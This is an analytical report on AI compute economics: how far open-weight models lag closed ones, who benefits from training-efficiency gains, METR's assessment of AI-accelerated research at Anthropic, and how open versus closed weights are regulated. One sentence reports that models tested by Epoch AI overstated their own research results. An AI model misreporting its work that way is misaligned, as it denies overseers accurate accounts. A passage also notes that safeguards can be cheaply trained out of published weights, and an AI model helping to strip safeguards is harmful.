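The measured lags offer a rough check on Ho's conclusion. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a follower with a tenth as much and no special advantages should be about ten months behind. Most measurements put open models four to eight months behind, which implies a 2.5- to 6-fold gap in effective compute. Advantages that only followers have would then be worth a factor of 1.6 to 4, close to Ho's guess. The longest lags on private tests, at ten months, would imply no such advantage.

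However, the budget gap may be much larger than tenfold, as it is between OpenAI's research spending and that of Z.ai and MiniMax. With a thirtyfold gap, followers would need advantages worth a factor of 5 to 12 to explain the same lags, which is more than Ho thinks distillation can provide. One explanation is that followers can partly avoid the failed experiments and unreleased models that take up much of leaders' budgets. Imitation would then help more than Ho allows, even though followers still run many experiments of their own. His conclusion seems sound for a tenfold gap in training compute, but it may underestimate how well a company can follow on a small research budget.

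### Who publishes weights, and who pays

The lag of open models also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private, leaving Amazon's Ergo as the best open model, the lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 1.9-fold in those extra 84 days. One company's decision can therefore matter as much as a method that nearly halves training costs only for open developers.

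Companies often change their minds about releasing models openly, and doing so doesn't require any change in the cost of training. In July 2024, when Meta's Llama models were the strongest open ones, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models were the way forward. Epoch AI recounts that by April 2026, Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model and planned to keep the next generation closed, though it also spoke of "eventually" offering open versions. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, including Qwen4-Max, while publishing many others. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after R1's success.

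Once a model's weights are published, other developers can use its abilities immediately, including companies in the leaders' own country. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and that Western developers use Chinese models as teachers when training their own. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

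Companies that publish weights have trouble earning money from their models' popularity, because competition from hosting companies leaves them little margin to pay for the next model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the supply of open models therefore depends entirely on economics, however much people want them. In mid-2026, he expected Chinese open developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year, and expected their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Recent releases from Moonshot and Amazon don't yet test that forecast, because on that schedule the effect would mostly appear in 2027.

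Some sponsors don't need to profit from the model itself. Amazon can earn money from the servers customers use to run Ergo, and Nvidia, which publishes its own Nemotron models, sells the chips. Lambert also expects new kinds of funding from governments and companies that don't want to depend on a few private firms for access to AI. He thinks a ban on open models would fail because some other country would pay to train a model near the frontier and publish it, since training one costs little compared with running AI on a large scale.

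Cheaper training makes it easier to find sponsors for a model of fixed ability, but not for one that has to stay four months behind the leaders, because the leaders' spending on compute is rising several-fold a year.

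## Gains that closed developers keep to themselves

A better training method helps its inventor at once, but it helps rivals only after they learn about it. If methods improve g-fold a year and each one takes d months to spread, the leader's methods are ahead of everyone else's by a factor of about

g<sup>d/12</sup>.

If efficiency triples each year and rivals learn each new method six months late, the leader is 1.7 times as efficient as they are. That advantage grows to 3 times if the leader keeps its methods secret for a year, or if it makes two years' worth of discoveries in one year (a ninefold gain) and keeps each one secret for six months. Rivals often work out a secret method within months, so a leader may gain more from finding new methods faster than from guarding them better. Private data can stay private for longer, because a rival that learns about a dataset still doesn't have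 it.

### What the leaders spend on experiments

Developers need compute for experiments to find new methods. In 2024, roughly 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work besides final training runs.

You calculates that spending on compute has since grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, as Downing estimates, at least $6 billion was left for research and training in those six months. That is about 55 times Z.ai's rate of spending in 2024 and 2025, though Z.ai has probably increased its budget too. Companies that look for new methods instead of copying them need to pay for their own failed experiments.

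Customers increasingly pay for the leaders' research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to produce better models.

The loop could also run in reverse. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it by the end of 2030, while much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of that loss must have come from something other than computing, since the quarter's compute bill of nearly $10 billion was well below its revenue of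 $17 billion, although Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

### What the leaders' own models do in research

A closed developer can use its newest model for research before anyone outside has access to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

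Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A 52-fold speedup is unlikely in a real training run, because engineers have already tuned that code.

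In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

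Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. It asked models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. The results show improvement between models, but they do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly.

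Epoch AI's tests suggest that models are still far from replacing researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models that had prior information about the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

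Large gains in personal productivity can also have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, and new methods also require compute for experiments. Better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. At either end of that range, the estimate implies that methods improve about 25% faster.

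### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on a leading developer's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for eleven weeks. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

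Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

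The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

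METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work, which is six times METR's estimate of the speed-up in the company's progress.

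Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it has methods its rivals lack, but they do not show how much compute those methods save.

The public also gets such information late. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

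A doubling in the speed of progress could imply a much larger private advantage than it seems to. Ho and colleagues' earlier results suggest that methods and compute each provided about half of the growth in ability. If compute is growing no faster than before, methods must account for the whole speed-up. They must then contribute three times as much as before, which means achieving three years of threefold gains in one year. The table applies this reasoning to METR's range and assumes that each method takes six months to spread.

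| Overall speed-up | Yearly efficiency gain from methods | Leader's private advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 1.7× |
| 1.3 | 6× | 2.4× |
| 2 | 27× | 5.2× |
| 3 | 243× | 16× |

The lower rows are implausible as estimates of savings in training compute. The calculation assumes that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, but reinforcement learning can raise scores on well-specified tasks by much more than its share of compute would suggest. The calculation also assumes that the new methods are secret, which critics of METR's interpretation give reasons to doubt.

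### The argument that reinforcement learning arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that Anthropic may be getting the same boost that OpenAI got earlier. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company seems to have had one doubling, at different times, rather than one from reasoning models and another from AI-assisted research, which together should have made progress four times as fast as it was at first.

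Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first part of this argument. Three of its four measures of ability showed acceleration, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Those three focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on WeirdML tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

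METR's strongest reply to sceptics is that scores for newer, unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that METR's graph also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. But nostalgebraist's account also predicts a lasting change, so the unreleased models' scores don't show whether reinforcement learning or AI-assisted research explains it.

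The two explanations have different consequences for followers. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how to train a reasoning model, so open developers already have the basic method. If Anthropic was mainly late to use it at scale, little of the speed-up is exclusive to Anthropic. If Anthropic's own models are finding new methods, its private advantage could keep growing. Either way, followers would need the compute and practice tasks to use reinforcement learning on the same scale.

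### The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves

Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so it offers a separate check on progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 to encourage shared safety standards, and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 base models, with a break in February 2026, and left out an unreleased internal model. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll.

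Over a short stretch of a scaling curve, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year before 2026, a fall seven times as fast in 2026 would require growth of 15<sup>7</sup>, or about 170 million-fold, that year. That is absurd, so either OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was unusually slow or the loss figures are not fully comparable. If growth was instead 15-fold in 2026, it would have been only about 1.5-fold a year before then.

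In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had a slow start because it failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, followed five or six months later, which was long enough for another very large training run. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and used the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative would have to improve on.

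Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, fits that account fairly well. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the speedup was less distinct than OpenAI's. It suggested that part of the difference may come from the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the curves can show changes in pace but not which company's models predict better.

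The measurements may explain some of the change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer fragments makes each prediction harder, which could make the earlier progress look slower than it was. The test text is also all code, and Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code could improve on OpenAI's test without improving as much elsewhere.

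None of this explains why the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index show no matching break. METR suggests that longer outputs are the reason, in a December 5 research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Models can use many output tokens on both indexes, so OpenAI's scores could have risen steadily, first through better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, while its loss hardly changed, and then through better pretraining in 2026. This is plausible because Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's scores but barely changed its loss.

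### How outsiders could tell better methods from more compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute rather than time, because loss can fall over time through either a private efficiency gain or a larger training run. If a new model falls below the curve that older models follow, its developer has found better methods or data, while a model further along the same curve has only used more compute.

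When a company does not disclose its training compute, outsiders can sometimes work out an upper limit. Suppose chip sales and satellite images show that a company had at most 100,000 chips for a 90-day run. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves a quarter of that, the run used at most about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If reaching the model's loss would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> operations on the old curve, the company's new methods are at least five times as efficient. If open developers' methods became three times as efficient over the same period, the company has kept at least a 1.7-fold gain private.

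This test requires a loss that everyone can measure on the same text. Open developers cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code, and companies rarely give outsiders access to their base models. Benchmarks are easier to run, but they mix the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer outputs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

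Evaluators with inside access can learn more than outsiders. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it saw internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies allocate compute, how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to have several outside organisations monitor such figures. A breakdown of compute would be most useful if it separated experiments from final training runs and counted computing operations as well as dollars, since companies use different chips and pay different prices.

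The lag of open models behind closed ones is a cruder check. A growing private advantage should eventually lengthen that lag, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on December 3. This is evidence against a large private gain in the models that closed developers have released. It doesn't rule out one in models they are still using internally, and OpenAI's chart includes such a model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

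### Whether open developers can speed up their own research

Open developers can use the best research assistant without building it. Even strong closed developers may rely on a rival's models. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most staff at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's. Open models can also help with research. Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed about half of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's version of the NanoGPT contest.

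But buyers get new models later than the closed developer's own staff, who can use them for months before release. METR treated the date when most Anthropic staff got access as an important measure of progress. Regional blocks and terms of use also limit access, especially for Chinese developers. An open developer that relies on open models avoids those limits but has to work with somewhat weaker assistants.

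Compute for experiments is the harder limit. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if the pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, extra research labour must help even when compute is scarce. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

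AI assistance may even remove the advantage that some followers get from cheaper staff. Suppose testing an idea costs a leader $2,000 in salaries and $1,000 in compute, while a follower pays half as much for staff. The follower spends $2,000 per test to the leader's $3,000, so it can test 1.5 times as many ideas per dollar. If AI makes the labour almost free, both pay about $1,000. Both can then test more ideas, but lower salaries no longer help the follower make up for its smaller budget.

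Open developers can probably get much of the benefit in writing code and running small experiments. Z.ai's disclosed research budget of $216 million could pay for 12,000 projects like the $18,000 one that Claude's agents completed. But the result of that project did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and experiments on those models cost far more.

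## Working through a tenfold and a hundredfold gain

Suppose a closed developer can spend $100 million on a training run and an open-weight follower can spend $10 million. Both pay the same price for compute, so the leader can buy ten times as much. The leader has just spent its whole budget on a model that the follower wants to match. A third group, perhaps a start-up or a few universities working together, can spend $1 million.

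These round numbers are illustrative, but they are close to real ones. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The ratios between single companies are larger. OpenAI's research compute cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's. The ratios are smaller for final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimate took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. By those estimates, OpenAI spent about 18 times as much on final runs as Z.ai and 15 times as much as MiniMax. Between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimated ratio is only about seven. Ten is therefore a reasonable starting point, though towards the low end.

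### Five ways to share the gain

An efficiency gain changes the ratio of effective compute only if the two developers receive different amounts of it:

new ratio = old ratio × leader's gain ÷ follower's gain.

The table applies this to five cases. In the last one, a $100 million run gets the full gain, and the gain shrinks by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold reduction in the size of the run. This pattern roughly matches what happened when transformers replaced LSTMs.

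| Who gets the gain | Gain | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's | New cost of the $100 million model | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10× | 10 | $10 million | Leader and follower |
| Everyone at once | 100× | 10 | $1 million | All three |
| Others a year after the leader | 10× | 100 for a year, then 10 | $10 million for the leader, and for others after a year | Leader, then also the follower |
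| Others a year after the leader | 100× | 1,000 for a year, then 10 | $1 million for the leader, and for others after a year | Leader, then all three |
| Leader only | 10× | 100 | $10 million for the leader, $100 million for others | Leader |
| Leader only | 100× | 1,000 | $1 million for the leader, $100 million for others | Leader |
| Follower only | 10× | 1 | $10 million for the follower, $100 million for others | Leader and follower |
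| Follower only | 100× | 0.1 | $1 million for the follower, $100 million for others | Leader and follower |
| Everyone, but more in big runs | 10× | 24 | $19 million | Leader |
| Everyone, but more in big runs | 100× | 24 | $3.6 million | Leader and follower |

The table holds budgets and all other progress constant, and "cost" means only the compute for the final run.

If everyone gets the gain at once, the follower can train the $100 million model, but the leader still outspends it ten to one. The gap in loss between their models shrinks somewhat.

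When the efficiency gain depends on scale, the follower benefits less than the headline gain suggests. With a tenfold gain, the follower's $10 million run gets only a 4.1-fold saving. Matching the old model would take a $19 million run, which the follower cannot afford. Even a hundredfold gain makes the old model only about 28 times cheaper to match, because the matching run is smaller and smaller runs get less of the gain.

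A delay is likely when a closed developer makes the discovery. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread through leaks, departing staff, or rivals who discover them independently. If the leader found a new tenfold gain every year and each took a year to spread, the ratio would stay at 100 permanently.

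Getting a single gain late sets the follower back by less time than the size of the gain suggests. Suppose both developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year from other causes. If both get a sudden gain at once, the follower reaches the leader's new level in about 10 months. If the follower gets the gain a year late, it reaches that level after 12 months, on the day the gain arrives. If the leader keeps the gain to itself, the follower needs 20 months to reach that level after a tenfold gain and 31 months after a hundredfold gain.

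### A small developer with a large gain

A start-up called Magic has come close to an example of the follower-only case. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $500,000. A larger run, at about $4 million, achieved a lower loss than any open base model Magic tested. (A base model is one that has had only pretraining.) Magic estimates that matching that loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

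However, Magic could compare its models only with open ones, because closed developers do not release their base models. If OpenAI and Anthropic have already found many of the same savings, Magic's advantage over them is much smaller than fiftyfold. After a short course of reinforcement learning, Magic's model scored 72% on private competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75% for Kimi K3, 98% for Claude 5.1 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The other developers probably used far more reinforcement learning, so this is not a fair test of Magic's pretraining, but it does show how much work remains after a cheap base model has been trained.

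The saving also varies by subject. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately gives low priority to some subjects, such as local news and sport, so its recipe partly reflects a choice about what the model should know.

A follower is unlikely to keep such a gain to itself for long. Leaders can hire its researchers or, knowing that the improvements exist, look for them independently. Once a leader has them too, the ratio returns to ten, and the leader can use them in a much larger training run.

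### Gains that existing trends already include

If methods become three to five times as efficient each year and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of training a given model falls tenfold in 14 to 18 months and a hundredfold in 28 to 37 months. After about a year and a half, the follower could therefore train the $100 million model on its fixed budget without any breakthrough. Extrapolating these trends and then adding a tenfold gain for "expected progress" counts the same improvement twice.

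When costs fall faster than the trend, the excess over the trend matters. If costs fell tenfold in six months, ordinary progress would account for a factor of about 2.1 to 2.7, leaving an unexpected gain of about fourfold.

Some apparent jumps come from applying several years of research at once. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated may be an example, since gw attributed much of it to two years of ordinary research that OpenAI applied together. Threefold gains in each of two years make a ninefold gain, which would look almost like our sudden tenfold case on a chart, even though it only took OpenAI to where steady progress would have put it. A rival that had already adopted the same ideas one by one would not need to catch up.

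Magic calculates that its training recipe became 505 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, with most of the gain in the last few months. But its early training runs kept failing, and the first 6- to 24-fold of the improvement only brought it level with the open models it uses for comparison.

A jump well ahead of the trend is still possible. Lorica reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

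### What a sudden gain would change

Better chips take time to have an effect because someone has to make, sell and install them, but a better training method can work on chips that people already own.

The five largest American developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that this was probably less than half of the world total, so others probably had more than 6 million. If everyone got a tenfold better method, those other chips could do as much training as 60 million could before. But many of them are being used to serve customers, and nobody could connect them all for one training run.

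A single training run would need only a tiny fraction of existing chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a $100 million run uses about 23,000 H100s for 90 days. Training the same model in the same time would take 2,300 after a tenfold gain and 230 after a hundredfold gain. If progress were gradual, governments and companies would have one to three years to prepare for many more potential developers, but after a sudden gain they might not know which existing chip owners had started training.

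Rules based on spending would also stop working as intended. A law that covers training runs costing more than $50 million would apply to the $100 million model, but not after a tenfold gain cut its cost to $10 million. Ordinary progress would bring the cost below $50 million within about six months anyway, so the threshold would have to fall regularly to keep covering the same models, but a sudden gain would leave no time to lower it.

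The same applies to limits on operations. A run at the proposed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs about $2.2 million at the prices used for a GPT-4-sized run. After a hundredfold gain, it would match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at today's efficiency, which is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The cap would remain more effective if small runs gained less. Forethought cites an estimate that training became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 while runs grew, which means efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, training would have become only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

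A limit on ability would not have this weakness. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would apply to a $1 million model as much as to a $100 million one. But Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. The agreement also would not bind a small group that never signed it.

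### What the table leaves out

Leaders usually reinvest the money that efficiency saves them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use but total spending on it rises because people use so much more. If the leader responded to a tenfold gain by tripling its training budget to $300 million, while the follower still spent $10 million, the leader's budget would rise from 10 to 30 times the follower's, even though both got the same gain. Followers have less income to reinvest. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

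Experiments could matter even more. If final runs take 9.6% of a developer's research compute budget, as at OpenAI, a $100 million run comes with about $940 million of other research compute. Making only the final run ten times cheaper would cut the total by less than 9%. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the total would fall by about 20%. The total falls tenfold only if the experiments also become ten times cheaper and the developer runs no more of them than before.

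The follower would gain far more if it could skip experiments by copying what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu also calculate that MiniMax's share would be only about 12% without its video models. Magic's savings also took a lot of testing. It trained three models of different sizes to evaluate each change, then tried its recipe at a tenth of full size every few weeks. Many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones.

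A cheaper run still needs data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer that uses ten times as many operations should train on about 3.2 times as much text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, so a run with ten times the compute would need more than 100 trillion. Magic's estimate of over $100 million for DeepSeek's recipe doesn't account for whether that much text exists. Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms can reduce the need for data as well as compute. If they don't, the leader will run short of data first, which helps the follower unless the leader has private data.

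A cheaper training run also does not reduce salaries. Salaries may be less of a problem for followers, since Magic says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models.

Serving customers is a separate expense. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, according to Epoch AI. A better training method doesn't change the cost of serving unless it also produces models that are cheaper to run. An open-weight developer can let hosting companies pay for the servers, but those companies then collect most of the revenue.

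### If the leader has 3 or 30 times the compute

With a ratio of 3, the follower can spend $33 million on a run, and with a ratio of 30 it can spend $3.3 million. The table shows the ratio of effective compute after the gain. Where tenfold and hundredfold gains lead to different ratios, the tenfold result is listed first.

| Who gets the gain | Starting ratio of 3 | Starting ratio of 10 | Starting ratio of 30 |
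|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Leader only, or before others get it | 30 or 300 | 100 or 1,000 | 300 or 3,000 |
| Follower only | 0.3 or 0.03 | 1 or 0.1 | 3 or 0.3 |
| Everyone, but more in big runs | 4.6 | 24 | 112 |

Access depends heavily on the starting ratio. After a shared tenfold gain, the $100 million model costs $10 million, which a follower with $33 million can easily afford but one with $3.3 million cannot. In the scale-dependent case, the poorest follower is still slightly short even after a hundredfold gain, with $3.3 million for a model that costs $3.6 million.

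The gap between the two developers depends most on who gets the gain. If both get it, raising the starting ratio from 3 to 30 raises the resulting ratio tenfold. If the starting ratio is 10, a hundredfold gain changes it to 0.1 when only the follower gets the gain and 1,000 when only the leader does, a 10,000-fold difference. Gains are unlikely to stay with one company forever, so in practice the gap depends on how many months a method takes to reach the follower and how much of the saving survives in smaller runs. Better estimates of those two numbers would be more useful than a more precise figure for the gain itself.

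### Signs of which case is under way

Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months and 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Changes from that baseline would help to tell the cases apart:

- **Everyone gets the gain.** Open and closed developers would both need less compute for a given loss, and the price of a fixed level of ability would fall quickly. The lag in months would stay about the same or shrink if progress sped up.
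- **The follower gets it late.** The lag would grow for some months, then drop sharply when an open developer published a model trained with the new method.
- **Only the leader gets it.** The lag would keep growing although open developers' budgets were rising as fast as the leader's. Closed models would also improve by more than their training compute could explain.
- **Only the follower gets it.** A model with a small, verifiable compute budget would match the closed leaders on private tests in many subjects. Magic's model would be a candidate if outsiders could test it.
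- **Big runs gain more.** The measured saving would grow between runs of, say, 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Small-scale contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun would show little of the improvement, and models that fit on a consumer graphics card might no longer match the frontier within a year, as Epoch AI found in 2025.

A sudden gain should also cause a sharp drop, within months, in the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, and the drop should appear at more than one developer if the method has spread. If only one company shows a drop after a long flat stretch, it is at least as likely to have applied a backlog of older ideas as to have discovered something new.

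## What this means for the case for closed development

A company that keeps a model's weights closed retains control over how people use them, which it would lose by publishing them. Everyone else has to trust the company to use that control well. The control is most valuable while nobody else has a similar model, so cheaper training can reduce its value by making it easier for others to build one.

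### Arguments for keeping weights closed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the safety argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer with a long lead can stop for tests, or adopt a safety method that makes its system slower, without losing its place. Sharing code and research shortens the lead, and in a close race a developer that stops may lose. Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the period when very advanced AI arrives.

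*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) looks specifically at published weights. A company that runs its model as a service can refuse dangerous requests, block people who keep trying, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the safeguards away. In a report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that doing this to Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. The developer also can't reliably withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because people adapt and rename the copies and build them into other products, where the developer may never find them.

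A closed developer can also give defenders time, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It can charge for access and use the income for further research. Some of that research is on safety, but the income also funds the AI development race that worried Bostrom.

### Arguments for publishing them

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics should measure the marginal risk of open models, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. Most of the studies they reviewed had not fully done this, so there was too little evidence to say how much risk open models added for many kinds of misuse. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model directly, make it harder for a few companies to dominate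 the market, and let more people decide how models should behave.

American companies now use these freedoms on a large scale. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba and has paid it nothing, so Alibaba can't raise the price or switch the models off.

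Nearly 200 American startups wrote to the Trump administration in July 2026, after talk of blocking Chinese open models. Their main concern was competition. According to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026), they expected a ban to put hundreds of young companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead. The startups have an obvious interest in free models, but this also supports their argument, since they could not build the same products at the leaders' prices.

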